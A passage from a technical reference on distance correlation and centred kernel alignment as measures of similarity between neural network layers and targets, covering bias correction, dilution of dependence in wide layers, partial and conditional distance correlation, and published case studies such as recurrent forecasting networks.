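Most of the evidence that this bias can change a study's conclusions comes from work using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the idea that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. They used 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models, with layer widths from about a fifth of the sample size to eight times it. Uncorrected CKA correlated with model capability at 0.86. After they corrected for the scores of shuffled data, the correlation fell to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. A measure based on which examples are nearest neighbours still showed the trend. The rise in overall similarity, as measured by CKA, was therefore largely a result of layer width and of searching over more layers.

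Destroying a signal can also raise uncorrected scores. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a language model's activations, or shuffling the pairing, increased uncorrected CKA but not corrected CKA. In comparisons between networks and brain recordings, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that uncorrected CKA barely changed when the data were shuffled, while corrected CKA distinguished true pairs from shuffled ones.

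The uncorrected distance correlation is suspect for the same reason whenever the layers differ in width. These results don't give the size of its error, though, because distance correlation uses different quantities.

### What to report beside each score

A reader can judge a score much more easily if the following appear beside it:

- the number of independent examples, n, and the layer width
- R*, identified as an estimate of R²
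- the mean and 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, computed with the same version of the coefficient as the score they accompany

Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles to set a 95% threshold, but a precise p-value requires more shuffles. Shuffling should come after every choice about pooling and scaling, so that the shuffled scores use exactly the same activations as the real score.

The comparison below uses two invented layers, 1,000 examples and a single-number target. The null figures were calculated for this reference and assume independent normal units of equal variance.

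| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 64 | 1,024 |
| R_n | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Shuffled R_n, mean | 0.159 | 0.225 |
| Shuffled R_n, 95th percentile | 0.166 | 0.227 |
| R* | 0.017 | 0.0004 |
| Shuffled R*, 95th percentile | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Someone who compared only the R_n values would wrongly pick Layer B, which has the higher R_n but scores no better than shuffled data. Layer A scores well above its null level, although its R* of 0.017 corresponds to an R of only about 0.13.

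A study that reports only its best layer needs to compare that layer's score with the highest score across all layers in each shuffle, as described earlier for testing many layers. When Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated synthetic networks, the highest CKA between any two layers was greater for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Correcting each pair of layers separately did not remove the effect.

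For a large, well-behaved sample, the shuffled control may confirm that there is little to correct. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units on 25,000 examples, and its corrected CKA for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054. Reporting this maximum lets readers rule out leftover upward bias, but scores from layers of different widths are still not fully comparable, because width can also hide real dependence.

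## Why wide layers can hide real dependence

Bias correction removes the part of a score that independent data would also produce. The corrected score estimates the population value R², which can be close to zero in a wide layer even when the layer determines the target. Dueck and colleagues proved this for normal data. In Edelmann and colleagues' restatement, the activations and target are jointly normal, and the units within each are independent with variance 1. If the layer grows while the target's dimension stays fixed, R tends to 0 regardless of how the two depend on each other.

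This is usually the case when someone scores thousands of units against a single price or a yes-or-no label. Edelmann and colleagues add that the two distortions can occur together. If the number of examples is fixed and the target is wide but much narrower than the layer, the uncorrected sample score can approach 1 while the population score approaches 0.

### A target that copies one unit

Suppose a layer has p independent, normally distributed units with variance 1, and the target is an exact copy of the first unit. A linear probe recovers the target perfectly by giving that unit a weight of 1 and all others 0. The distance correlation is still small in a wide layer, because R² is approximately 0.89/√p (a large-width approximation derived for this reference). The next table compares this approximation with exact values from Dueck and colleagues' formula.

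| Layer width p | R, approximation | R, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The approximation works because distances in a wide layer are nearly equal, as the previous section showed. The squared distance between two activations x and x′ stays close to its average of 2p, so a typical distance is τ = √(2p). Over such a narrow range, the square root is almost a straight line:

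|x − x′| ≈ τ + (|x − x′|² − τ²) / (2τ)

The squared distance equals |x|² + |x′|² − 2x·x′, where x·x′ is the sum of the products of matching units. Double-centring removes every term that depends on only one example, leaving about −(x·x′)/τ.

The squared distance variance of the layer is then the average of (x·x′)²/τ², which is p/(2p) = 1/2 at any width. The squared distance covariance is the average product of −(x·x′)/τ and the target distance |y − y′|. Only the first unit is related to the target, so the other p − 1 products average to zero. The average of x₁x₁′|x₁ − x₁′| is −0.564, so the squared distance covariance is 0.564/√(2p), or 0.399/√p. A standard normal target has a squared distance variance of 0.401, so R² ≈ (0.399/√p) / √(0.5 × 0.401) ≈ 0.89/√p.

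The target accounts for one of p equally large contributions to the distance between two activations, and the others act as noise. Rotating the layer's activations doesn't change the score, so the same numbers apply if the target is any weighted sum of the units.

A test can detect dependence even when the score is only 0.12. With 4,096 units, about 170 examples give an even chance of rejecting independence at the 5% level (calculated for this reference from the normal limit of Gao and colleagues). Most readers would consider such a score negligible and might mistake it for evidence of a weak relationship.

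### What a small target still registers

The same expansion shows which kinds of dependence contribute to the score when the layer is wide and the target is small. For any layer whose distances are all roughly equal,

V²(X, Y) ≈ (1/τ) Σ M_i, where M_i = −E[(x_i − μ_i)(x_i′ − μ_i)|y − y′|]

Here μ_i is the mean of unit i, and the sum runs over all units. M_i is the square of the martingale difference divergence. *Conditional Mean and Quantile Dependence Testing in High Dimension* (2017) explains that this divergence fully characterises whether the mean of one variable depends on another, so M_i is zero exactly when the mean of unit i is the same at every value of the target. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) also arrives at a sum of these divergences when the dimension of one variable grows and that of the other stays fixed.

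A wide layer's score therefore depends almost entirely on how the units' means change with the target. Suppose the target is the square of the first unit. At any value of the target, the unit is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is always zero and the leading term vanishes. The next term of the expansion gives R² ≈ 0.64/p^1.5. The unit alone scores about 0.54 against its square, but a layer of 64 units scores about 0.035 (calculated for this reference).

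The score is higher in the reverse arrangement, where one unit in a layer of 64 computes the square of a normally distributed target. That unit's mean changes with the target, and the layer scores about 0.17. The Pearson correlation is zero in both cases. The XOR target from earlier behaves like the first case because neither unit's mean depends on it. Its score falls from 0.53 with two units to about 0.03 with 64 (also calculated for this reference).

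With two classes, distance correlation in a wide layer can also detect a difference in total variance. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* studies the quantity called D earlier, which compares distances between the classes with distances within them. In high dimensions, its leading term is zero exactly when the classes have the same mean activation and the same total variance. A layer whose units all vary more for one class than for the other can therefore still score well. The expansion above leaves out this effect because it uses one typical distance for all pairs. Differences confined to the correlations between units, or to the shape of their distributions, leave the leading term at zero.

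### When the target is wide as well

If the target is another layer or a full vector of logits, the expansion applies to both sides. The centred distances are then approximately proportional to dot products, and the squared distance covariance becomes

V²(X, Y) ≈ (1/τ) Σ cov(x_i, y_j)²

where the sum runs over every pair of a unit and a target component, and τ is now the product of the two typical distances. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, proved the corresponding result for samples. Both dimensions must grow, the number of examples must stay fixed or grow more slowly, and the components on each side must not depend too strongly on one another.

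Covariance measures only linear relationships. If no unit has a linear relationship with any component of the target, the sum is zero, however strong the nonlinear dependence. In this setting the corrected score is almost the same as the RV coefficient, the linear measure that uses squared distances, so distance correlation has almost no advantage for finding nonlinear dependence. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a related measure that replaces distances with a similarity function, for the usual Gaussian and Laplacian functions.

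Their simulations show that a layer with as few as 30 units can be wide enough to hide dependence. Each target component was a nonlinear function of the matching unit, chosen so that all covariances were zero. They generated 5,000 datasets per setting and used 200 shuffles for each test. The table gives the share of datasets with 60 examples in which a test using the joint score, computed from whole vectors, rejected independence at the 5% level.

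| Units | Target components | 5 units | 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | squares | 99.4% | 34.6% |
| Correlated, normal | squares | 100% | 82.4% |
| Independent, normal | log of absolute value | 80.2% | 12.2% |
| Independent, uniform | squares | 81.6% | 12.5% |

A test that instead summed the distance covariances between single units and single target components rejected independence in every dataset in all eight settings. The data therefore contained ample evidence of dependence, but the joint score diluted it.

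For linear relationships, the joint score has a small advantage. Zhu and colleagues showed that for normal data with independent units on each side, the summed score has 79% to 100% of the joint score's signal.

### Correlated units and effective dimension

Real units are correlated, so a layer's effective width is usually smaller than the number of units. Whether this helps depends on the direction in which the target lies. Let d be the effective width defined in the previous section, and let s be the share of the layer's total variance along one principal direction. For normal activations, a target that follows this direction has

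R² ≈ 0.89 × s × √d

This approximation, derived for this reference, requires d to be fairly large. With p independent, equally variable units, s is 1/p and d is p, which gives the earlier result.

The share s cannot exceed 1/√d, so R² cannot exceed about 0.89 at any effective width. In a layer of 4,096 units with an effective width of 100, a single direction can hold up to about 10% of the variance, and a target along such a direction would have a distance correlation of about 0.94. A target along a direction with 0.1% of the variance would have a distance correlation of only 0.09, less than the 0.12 for 4,096 independent units. A small effective width therefore raises the distance correlation for targets along the main directions and can lower it for the rest.

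Redundancy raises R from 0.12 to about 0.79 if 64 of the 4,096 units copy the target and the others are independent noise. A probe would predict the target perfectly in both cases. Whitening the layer would bring R back down to about 0.12.

Both s and d can be estimated from the covariance matrix of the activations. If d is in the hundreds, a low distance correlation with a small target is weak evidence that the layer lacks information about it.

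### What larger samples recover

The linear-only result assumes that the layer has far more units than the sample has observations. With independent, identically distributed components, the dimensions of both the activations and the target must be much greater than n², where n is the sample size. Gao and colleagues proved a result for narrower layers. Their theorem assumes that each target component is a symmetric function of the matching unit, which makes the dependence entirely nonlinear, and that units more than a fixed number of positions apart are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability of detecting the dependence tends to 1 if the width grows more slowly than √n.

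They tested this with targets made from the squares of normally distributed units and layers about 2√n units wide for n examples, using 2,000 datasets per setting. With 10 examples and 6 units, the test detected the dependence 28% of the time. The detection rate rose to 82% with 100 examples and 20 units, and to 96% with 160 examples and 26 units. When neighbouring units had a correlation of 0.5, the rate with 100 examples was 99%, which fits the higher power that Zhu and colleagues found for correlated units.

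The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Meeting it would take far more than 16 million examples for a layer of 4,096 units, but fewer can be enough to detect dependence. For independent units and their squares, R² is about 0.75/p (derived for this reference). This predicts a detection rate of 84% with 100 examples and 20 units, close to the simulated 82%. By the same reasoning, a 50% chance of detection takes about three examples per unit, or 12,700 examples for 4,096 units.

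That estimate applies when every unit contributes to the dependence. If the target is the square of one of 4,096 units, it takes nearly a million examples to have an even chance of detecting the dependence. Larger samples give a more precise estimate of the small population score but don't raise it.

### Scoring units separately

The most direct remedy is to compute a distance correlation between each unit and the target, then combine the results. The analyst can add them up, as Zhu and colleagues do with distance covariances, or keep only the highest, as Shen (2020) proposes in *High-Dimensional Independence Testing and Maximum Marginal Correlation*. The table, calculated for this reference, shows roughly how many examples each method needs for a 50% chance of detecting the dependence at the 5% level. It assumes 4,096 independent standard normal units and a single-number target that depends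 on one of them.

| Score | Target copies the unit | Target is the unit's square |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score of the whole layer | 170 | 960,000 |
| Sum of the unit scores | 150 | 510 |
| Highest unit score | 20 | 60 |

The highest score does best here because only one unit matters. Shen ran simulations with 100 examples in which the target depended on a weighted sum of five units' values, their squares, or the fourth roots of their absolute values. As the layer widened, the highest score kept almost perfect power, while the joint and average scores lost power. They lost it most slowly when the target was linear.

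Shen also proves that if the share of dependent dimensions shrinks, the joint score tends to zero while the highest unit score does not. Shen concludes that only the highest unit score gives a consistent test, meaning one whose power tends to 1, but the joint score sometimes does too. A test compares the score with its random variation under independence, which shrinks as 1/n. When the target copies one unit, the joint R² shrinks as 1/√p, which is slower than 1/n as long as p grows more slowly than n². Shen's theorem already assumes this, so the joint test still detects the copy. When the target is the square of one unit, the joint R² shrinks as 1/p^1.5, and the joint test fails once p grows faster than n^(2/3).

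Unit scores can miss dependence that involves several units together. In the extreme case of XOR, every unit score is zero. Gao and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which the target is the square of the sum of all units, divided by p, and neighbouring units have a correlation of 0.7. The joint score had much more power than the summed score, while the RV coefficient's power stayed low as the sample grew. Reporting both joint and unit scores can therefore detect more kinds of dependence than reporting either alone, provided that the analyst counts both when correcting for multiple tests.

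For a single-number target, unit scores take less computation than the joint score because they can be computed with the fast sorting algorithms. With 10,000 examples and 4,096 units, the unit scores take about half a billion steps, while the distances for the joint score take about 400 billion. This advantage disappears for a wide target, because 4,096 target components would make nearly 17 million pairs of units and components to score.

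A permutation test repeats this computation for every shuffle. Shen replaces the shuffling with a formula based on the chi-square test. If R*_max is the highest corrected score among pq pairs, the p-value is 1 − P(χ² < n × R*_max + 1)^(pq), where χ² has one degree of freedom. The formula treats the pairs as independent. When units duplicate one another, there are fewer independent chances of a high score, so the p-value is too large and the test loses some power.

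### Changing the distance or projecting the layer

*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* approximates the summed score with less computation. It replaces straight-line distance with the square root of city-block distance, √(Σ|x_i − x_i′|), and a score of zero still means independence. In a wide layer, the first-order expansion of this distance sums the absolute difference in each unit instead of the squared difference, so the score still captures nonlinear relationships between single units and the target. The calculation needs only one distance matrix for the activations and one for the target.

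With the new distance, the score still falls as the layer gets wider. If the target copies one of 4,096 independent units, R is only about 0.13. If the target is the square of that unit, R is about 0.07, compared with 0.002 for straight-line distance (calculated for this reference). The new distance therefore helps much more with detecting dependence than with interpreting the score.

Another option is to project the layer onto fewer dimensions before scoring it. Principal components are a simple choice, and a permutation test remains valid because they depend only on the activations. They help when the target depends on the directions that vary most, but they remove the signal if it depends only on discarded directions. The time-saving random projections described earlier don't reduce the dilution, because their average approximates the same joint distance covariance.

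The analyst can also use the target to choose the projection, for example by fitting the weighted sum of units that best predicts the target. The fitting and the scoring must then use separate examples. With 4,096 units and 1,000 examples, some weighted sum will generally match any target exactly, even random numbers, so scoring the same examples would give 1 even if the layer and the target were unrelated. On new examples, a well-chosen projection would raise the copied-unit score from 0.12 to nearly 1. But this method is a linear probe, with the fitting choices and data requirements that distance correlation was supposed to avoid.

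## Measuring what a layer adds beyond the input or another layer

A score well above its null level may reflect only a simple property of the input. Suppose a network classifies photographs as indoor or outdoor. Outdoor photographs are usually brighter, so a layer that passed on only the average brightness would still depend on the ground truth, and a permutation test would detect that dependence. Forecasting has the same problem, because the last value of a series is often a good guess at the next one. If the values are normally distributed and neighbouring ones have a Pearson correlation of 0.95, a layer that only copied the last value would have a distance correlation of 0.93 with the next (calculated for this reference).

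### Scoring the raw input

The simplest remedy is to measure the raw input's distance correlation with the same target as a baseline, using the same examples and the same version of the coefficient. If the layer scores clearly higher than the input, the gain comes from how the layer arranges the examples, not from added information, as in comparisons between successive layers. If the two scores are about equal, there is no evidence that the network's processing has brought the arrangement closer to the target.

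The distance correlation between the raw input and the output can be low even when the output depends strongly on some property of the input. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a strong relationship confined to a few directions can have little effect on a score computed over all of them. Scoring the suspected property, such as brightness or the last input value, on its own as well can reveal such a relationship. Text has no natural raw vector, but word counts can serve as one. A copy of the network with random weights is another useful baseline because it shows how much of the score was present before training.

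Comparing a layer's score with a baseline doesn't show whether the two reflect the same information. Suppose the hidden layer of the flat-pricing network has an R* of 0.40 with the sale price, and floor area alone has 0.50. The layer may carry only a distorted version of floor area, or it may also carry the age of the building. Distinguishing these cases requires a method that considers the layer, floor area and sale price together.

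### Partial distance correlation

Székely and Rizzo developed partial distance correlation for this purpose. It treats each U-centred distance matrix as a vector with one component for each pair of examples. The bias-corrected distance covariance V* is the inner product of two such vectors, and R* is the cosine of the angle between them.

Let Ã, B̃ and C̃ be the U-centred matrices of the activations x, the target y and a third variable z. The method removes from Ã and B̃ the part that points in the direction of C̃:

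Ã − [V*(x, z) / V*(z, z)] × C̃

B̃ − [V*(y, z) / V*(z, z)] × C̃

Both remainders are at right angles to C̃. The partial distance correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two remainders. *Mark distance correlation functions* (2026), which concerns measurements attached to points in space, describes it as a correlation of residuals, by analogy with ordinary partial correlation.

Székely and Rizzo explain that the original double-centring is unsuitable because subtracting one double-centred distance matrix from another usually gives a matrix that doesn't correspond to any set of points. With U-centring, every such difference is the U-centred distance matrix of some n points in at most n − 2 dimensions, so it still describes a sample of data.

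There is no need to compute the remainders, because the three pairwise coefficients are enough:

R*(x, y; z) = (R*_xy − R*_xz × R*_yz) / √((1 − R*_xz²)(1 − R*_yz²))

For the flats, let z be floor area, and suppose that R* is 0.40 between layer and price, 0.60 between layer and area, and 0.50 between price and area. The numerator is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10. The denominator is √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.693, so the partial distance correlation is 0.14. Floor area accounts for most, but not all, of the measured dependence between layer and price.

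The result is on the scale of R². Putting the square roots of the three coefficients into the formula would give 0.19, which is wrong on either scale (the square root of 0.14 is 0.38). The partial coefficient can be negative or larger than the original. If price and area had an R* of zero, the result would be 0.40/0.8 = 0.50, because removing area would remove variation in the layer that was unrelated to price. So 0.14 out of 0.40 is not the share of the score that floor area can't explain.

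### Why zero loses its meaning

Székely and Rizzo show that a partial distance correlation of zero is not equivalent to conditional independence, which means that two variables are independent among examples with the same value of a third. In one of their examples, X and Y are each the sum of Z and separate noise, where Z and the two noise terms are independent and standard normal. The population squared distance correlation (R²) is 0.2062 between X and Y and 0.4319 between each of them and Z. This gives a partial distance correlation of 0.0242, even though X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. They also construct normal variables that have a partial distance correlation of exactly zero but are conditionally dependent, with an ordinary partial correlation of −0.025.

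These discrepancies are small, but others are as large as possible. Let the input be x, and let both the layer and the target equal x². Once x is known, neither can vary, so they are conditionally independent, but their partial distance correlation given x is 1 (derived for this reference). This happens because the method subtracts a multiple of the distances between values of x, and no multiple of those matches the distances between values of x².

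Ordinary partial correlation can also be large when two variables are conditionally independent given a third, because it removes only the third variable's linear effect. *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas* (2026) gives an example of this in which the partial correlation comes arbitrarily close to 1.

Using the whole raw input as z may remove almost none of the dependence between layer and target. Suppose a layer copies one of 1,024 independent, normally distributed inputs, and the target has a Pearson correlation of 0.7 with that input. R² between layer and target is 0.42. The whole input determines the layer completely, but R² between them is only about 0.03, and the partial distance correlation is still 0.42 (calculated for this reference). Partial distance correlation works better with a specific, low-dimensional z, such as brightness.

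### What the partial test detects

A permutation test for partial distance correlation shuffles the examples in one of the two remainders and recomputes the inner product. When Székely and Rizzo simulated three unrelated variables, the test's false-positive rate at the 5% level was between 4.8% and 5.2%. This is close to the intended rate, but the simulation did not test the case where the third variable is related to the other two, which is what people suspect when they control for it.

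Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025), in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, also tested those cases. They generated 1,000 datasets per setting and tested each at the 5% level, with shuffling and with the chi-square formula. The two methods gave similar results; the table shows those from shuffling.

| How the data arose | Conditionally independent? | Share of datasets in which the test rejected |
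|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z unrelated | yes | about 5% |
| Z added to both X and Y | yes | 14–20% with 50 examples, 56–65% with 10,000, for most distributions |
| X and Y are nonlinear functions of Z, plus noise | yes | 0.2–81% with 10,000 examples, depending on the distribution of Z |
| X and Y both influence Z | no | about 5% with up to 500 examples |

The second row resembles Székely and Rizzo's normal example, and larger samples make the problem worse. In that example, the chi-square version would reject about half the time with a sample of about 120 (calculated for this reference). The partial distance correlation is indeed above zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the rejection that the variables are conditionally dependent. The very low rejection rates in the third row may not show that the test works either, since it detects only positive values and will rarely reject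 if the population value is negative.

Ordinary partial correlation kept its false-positive rate near 5% in nearly all the settings of the second row, where Z acts linearly, but the rate rose to 17–97% in the third row. The results rule out the partial distance correlation test as a general test of conditional independence. Kontemeniotis and colleagues suggest that it may be time to move beyond distance correlation altogether, but their results don't require this, because the ordinary permutation test performed well in their simulations of plain independence.

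### Conditional distance correlation

*Conditional Distance Correlation* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure that keeps the zero property. It replaces each characteristic function in the definition of distance covariance with the corresponding function conditional on Z = z. The resulting covariance is zero at almost every z exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z (Chakraborty and Shojaie, 2022, *Nonparametric Causal Structure Learning in High Dimensions*).

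Estimation is difficult when z is continuous because hardly any two examples share the same value. The estimator therefore gives more weight to examples whose z is close to the value in question, and a bandwidth sets how close they must be. A bandwidth that is too wide leaves differences in z that can create false dependence, while one that is too narrow leaves too few examples to use. The Python package hyppo chooses the bandwidth by a standard rule unless the user sets it. Chakraborty and Shojaie average the estimate over the observed values of z and set the threshold for their test with a local bootstrap, which resamples among examples with similar z.

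None of this works well if z is another wide layer, because few examples lie close together in many dimensions. If z is a single standard normal variable, 38% of examples lie within 0.5 of the centre. If z consists of ten independent standard normal variables, only about one example in four million lies within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the centre (calculated for this reference).

The calculation can also take a lot of memory. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, note that the naive version needs a table with n³ entries for a batch of n examples, or about half a gigabyte for 512 examples in 32-bit numbers. Their rearranged formula gives the same result with tables of n² entries, about one megabyte each. They use it during training to make predictions independent of a known source of bias, given the true answer. On six datasets, the method matched or beat existing ways of reducing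 bias. However, it needs data with some exceptions to the bias. For example, if a network is to learn to recognise waterbirds without relying on the water behind them, the data must include at least a few waterbirds on land.

When z has only a few values, these methods are unnecessary. The analyst can compute the ordinary score within each group of examples that share a value of z, as Kasieczka and Shih did for background jets, and can test it by shuffling targets only within groups. Conditional independence holds if and only if the population score is zero in every group. A continuous z such as brightness can be divided into bands, but this is cruder because brightness still varies within each band.

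### Comparing vision networks

Zhen and colleagues brought partial distance correlation to the attention of deep learning researchers with a paper that won the best paper award at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision. They first used ordinary distance correlation to compare a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with three ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters over the image. All four networks had been trained on ImageNet.

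The ViT's 63 layers formed many small blocks, and its shallow and deep layers were fairly similar. Most of the ResNets formed a few large blocks of more than 30 layers each, and their last few layers had little in common with the early ones. Between the two architectures, similarity was highest in the first sixth of the layers and lowest in the last few. Some of the early similarity may come from the width of the early layers, because early convolutional layers can have hundreds of thousands of values per image and the paper's formula has no bias correction.

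Zhen and colleagues then removed what one network's last hidden layer shared with another network and measured how closely the remainder matched the BERT vectors for the class names. The table gives some of their results, on the scale of R².

| Networks A and B | A | B | A after removing B | B after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and ResNet-18 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ViT and ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
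| ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.030 |

ResNet-152 adds almost nothing to ResNet-50 by this measure, although it is more accurate, at 82.5% against 79.0%. This result follows from the subtraction in the closed formula. The figures in all three rows fit a coefficient of about 0.45 to 0.5 between the two networks (calculated for this reference). With a coefficient of 0.5, the last row gives 0.021 − 0.5 × 0.037 = 0.0025. A network with a low score of its own will therefore have little left after the subtraction, even if half of its arrangement is unlike the other network's.

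They removed the second network's contribution from the first network's matrix but not from the class-name matrix. Correcting this would change the results by less than 0.1%, because the class-name scores are so small. The choice of target matters much more, because a network can separate the classes well without arranging them as BERT does.

In another experiment, they trained a second network with a penalty to keep its distance correlation with the first low. Images altered slightly to fool one network often fool others as well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a second ResNet-18 trained without the penalty classified 49% of one set of altered images correctly. With the penalty, this rose to 59%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.1% to 87.6%. The lower distance correlation therefore accompanied a real difference in the network's behaviour.

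### What a student network gains from its teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, partly to imitate another, the teacher. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* compares the student with a base model of the same architecture that learned from the data alone. It uses the projection from partial distance correlation to remove the base model's features from the student's, which leaves "distilled" features, and to remove the student's features from the base model's, which leaves "residual" features. Heatmaps mark the image regions associated with each set. The relevance score is the distance correlation between features extracted from those regions and the BERT vectors for the labels.

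With ResNet-50 as student and base model, distilled features scored higher than residual ones in 21 of 24 comparisons across two datasets, three distillation methods and four layers. The largest gap, 0.0258 against 0.0012, was in the last layer of a student trained to match the teacher's intermediate features on pictures of cats and dogs. Some gaps were far smaller, such as 0.0047 against 0.0049, and mean little without an estimate of sampling error.

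The study also found a case where distillation failed. A ResNet-18 that learned directly from the much larger ResNet-101 scored 0.0052 in its last layer, below the base model's 0.0063. With a ResNet-50 as an intermediate teacher, the score rose to 0.0082.

The heatmaps require more caution than the scores. The remainder after a projection is a table of adjusted distances between examples, with no units or image locations. Partial distance correlation doesn't provide the further step needed to trace it back to parts of an image. The student and the base model are also scored on different regions, so a difference between their scores partly reflects which regions the heatmaps highlighted.

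### Following feature use during training

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, tested conditional independence directly. For each of a set of human-defined features, they asked whether the network's predictions depended on the feature given the true label. The condition is necessary because an accurate classifier's predictions will depend on anything that is correlated with the label, whether or not the network uses it. (It also has an odd consequence: if the predictions were bare class labels and always correct, no feature would appear to be in use.)

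No test of conditional independence is reliable for every continuous distribution, so the study used a majority vote of three tests based on different principles, each at the 1% level. None used distance correlation. The vote helped when a network was trained to tell handwritten threes from eights, because one test flagged nearly every feature throughout training while the other two agreed on fewer.

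In a toy problem where only two of 100 inputs mattered, the proportion of inputs the network used fell from 0.26 at the start to 0.02, leaving only the two that mattered. Before that, it used three inputs for about 20 epochs (passes through the training data), during which its accuracy did not improve.

By contrast, in networks that learned to detect melanoma from more than 33,000 skin images, the share of twelve features in use rose to about 0.6 within about 200 batches. A network pre-trained on ImageNet relied more on irregular borders, while one trained from scratch relied more on structures visible under a dermatoscope. Both came to use the patient's age and sex, skin colour and the coloured patches that appear in some images. They also appeared to use the image's archive number, probably because it indicates which collection the image came from. A single score between activations and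 diagnosis would not have shown which features each network used or how that changed during training.

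## A published case: recurrent networks that forecast time series

Recurrent networks forecast some time series well and others badly, and the forecast error alone doesn't explain why. To find the reason, Salazar and Banerjee scored the networks' activations by their distance correlation with the value that came next. They concluded that the networks find the relevant past values but lose this information before making the forecast. They also published the forecast error beside every score, and these errors support only part of their conclusion.

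### The networks and the series

The study used Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. Each network processes a window of 20 consecutive values, one at a time. At each step, it combines the new value with its previous activation to produce a new activation of 64 numbers. After the last step, a dense layer computes the forecast as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the final activation, plus a constant.

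The paper calls the 20 steps layers, although they all share the same weights. Each layer reads one more value from the window than the previous layer. Layer 1 has read only the oldest value, 20 steps before the value to be forecast. Layer 16 has read up to five steps before the forecast value, and layer 20 has read the whole window.

Most series had 4,000 points, but the solar power series had 2,000 and the NASDAQ stock index series had 1,500. Salazar and Banerjee standardised each series, trained on the first 80% and measured forecast errors on the rest. They trained for 35 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001, and repeated the experiment 50 times per series. The scores measure the dependence between activations from the training windows and the true next value.

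Most of the series came from standard random processes:

- In an autoregressive process, AR(p), each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus fresh random noise.
- In a moving average process, MA(q), each value is fresh noise plus a weighted sum of the previous q noise terms. The network sees the values but never the noise terms themselves.
- In a GARCH process, each value is a random draw with mean zero. Its variance depends on recent squared values and recent variances, so calm and turbulent spells alternate.

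ARMA processes combine AR and MA terms. The descriptions above follow the usual definitions, but the paper's printed formulas leave the current noise out of the MA process and square the past variances in GARCH. In the AR equations the paper prints, only the longest lag has a nonzero coefficient. Its AR(8) series, for example, is 0.8 times the value eight steps earlier plus noise. The peaks it reports for AR(5), AR(10) and AR(20) fit the same pattern.

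### Scores and errors

The table gives some of the main results. The error is the mean squared error on the standardised test data, so always forecasting the mean would give an error of about 1.

| Series | Best layer's score | Final layer's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.025 |
| AR(5) | 0.916 | 0.436 | 0.100 |
| AR(20) | 0.964 | 0.356 | 1.281 |
| MA(1) | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.602 |
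| MA(20) | 0.435 | 0.093 | 1.056 |
| GARCH(2,2) | 0.264 | 0.259 | 1.037 |
| NASDAQ | 0.123 | 0.114 | 1.499 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which its text sometimes contradicts. In the text, the final AR(5) score is about 0.5 and all GARCH scores are below 0.25. The final scores for transformer oil temperature and solar power are 0.8 and 0.85 in the text, but 0.923 and 0.983 in the table. The table is more reliable because it reports exact values.

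The paper also reports percentage errors, but they are hard to use because standardised values are often close to zero, and dividing by them produces very large percentages. With 128 units instead of 64, the NASDAQ percentage error rose more than eightfold while the squared error rose by 4%.

### The case for information loss

For AR(20), the score is highest at layer 1, whose newest input is the value 20 steps before the target. For AR(5), it peaks at layers 1, 6, 11 and 16, whose newest inputs are 20, 15, 10 and 5 steps before the target. These are the lags at which the series is correlated with itself. Salazar and Banerjee infer that the activations identify the right lags.

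The scores then fall, usually over five or six layers. Salazar and Banerjee take the percentage drop from the best layer to the last as the share of information lost, following earlier work that treated distance correlation as a measure of the information in a layer. The drop is 52% for AR(5), 63% for AR(20) and 79% for MA(20). On this interpretation, a network forecasts poorly when the useful value lies far back in the window, because later inputs displace it before the dense layer makes the forecast.

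The errors appear consistent with the scores, since the rank correlation between final-layer score and error is −0.89 over all 16 series in the results table (calculated for this reference). Higher scores nearly always go with smaller errors. The drop also appeared when Salazar and Banerjee doubled the number of units, raised the learning rate or added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Salazar (2025), in *Advancing Time Series Forecasting*, repeats the results and the interpretation unchanged.

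### Similar scores, very different forecasts

The AR(5) and MA(1) networks have almost the same final-layer score, 0.436 and 0.418, but the MA(1) network's forecast error is six times larger. If the score measured how much useful information reached the dense layer, the two networks should have forecast about equally well.

The AR(5) network left about 10% of the variance unexplained, so its forecasts must have had a Pearson correlation of about 0.95 with the true values. This corresponds to a distance correlation of 0.93 under the formula of Székely and colleagues for normal data (calculated for this reference). The forecast is a weighted sum of the 64 final-layer units, so one direction in the layer has a distance correlation of about 0.93, while the layer as a whole has one of 0.436. Since a weighted sum still recovers nearly all of the useful information, the layer cannot have lost half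 of it.

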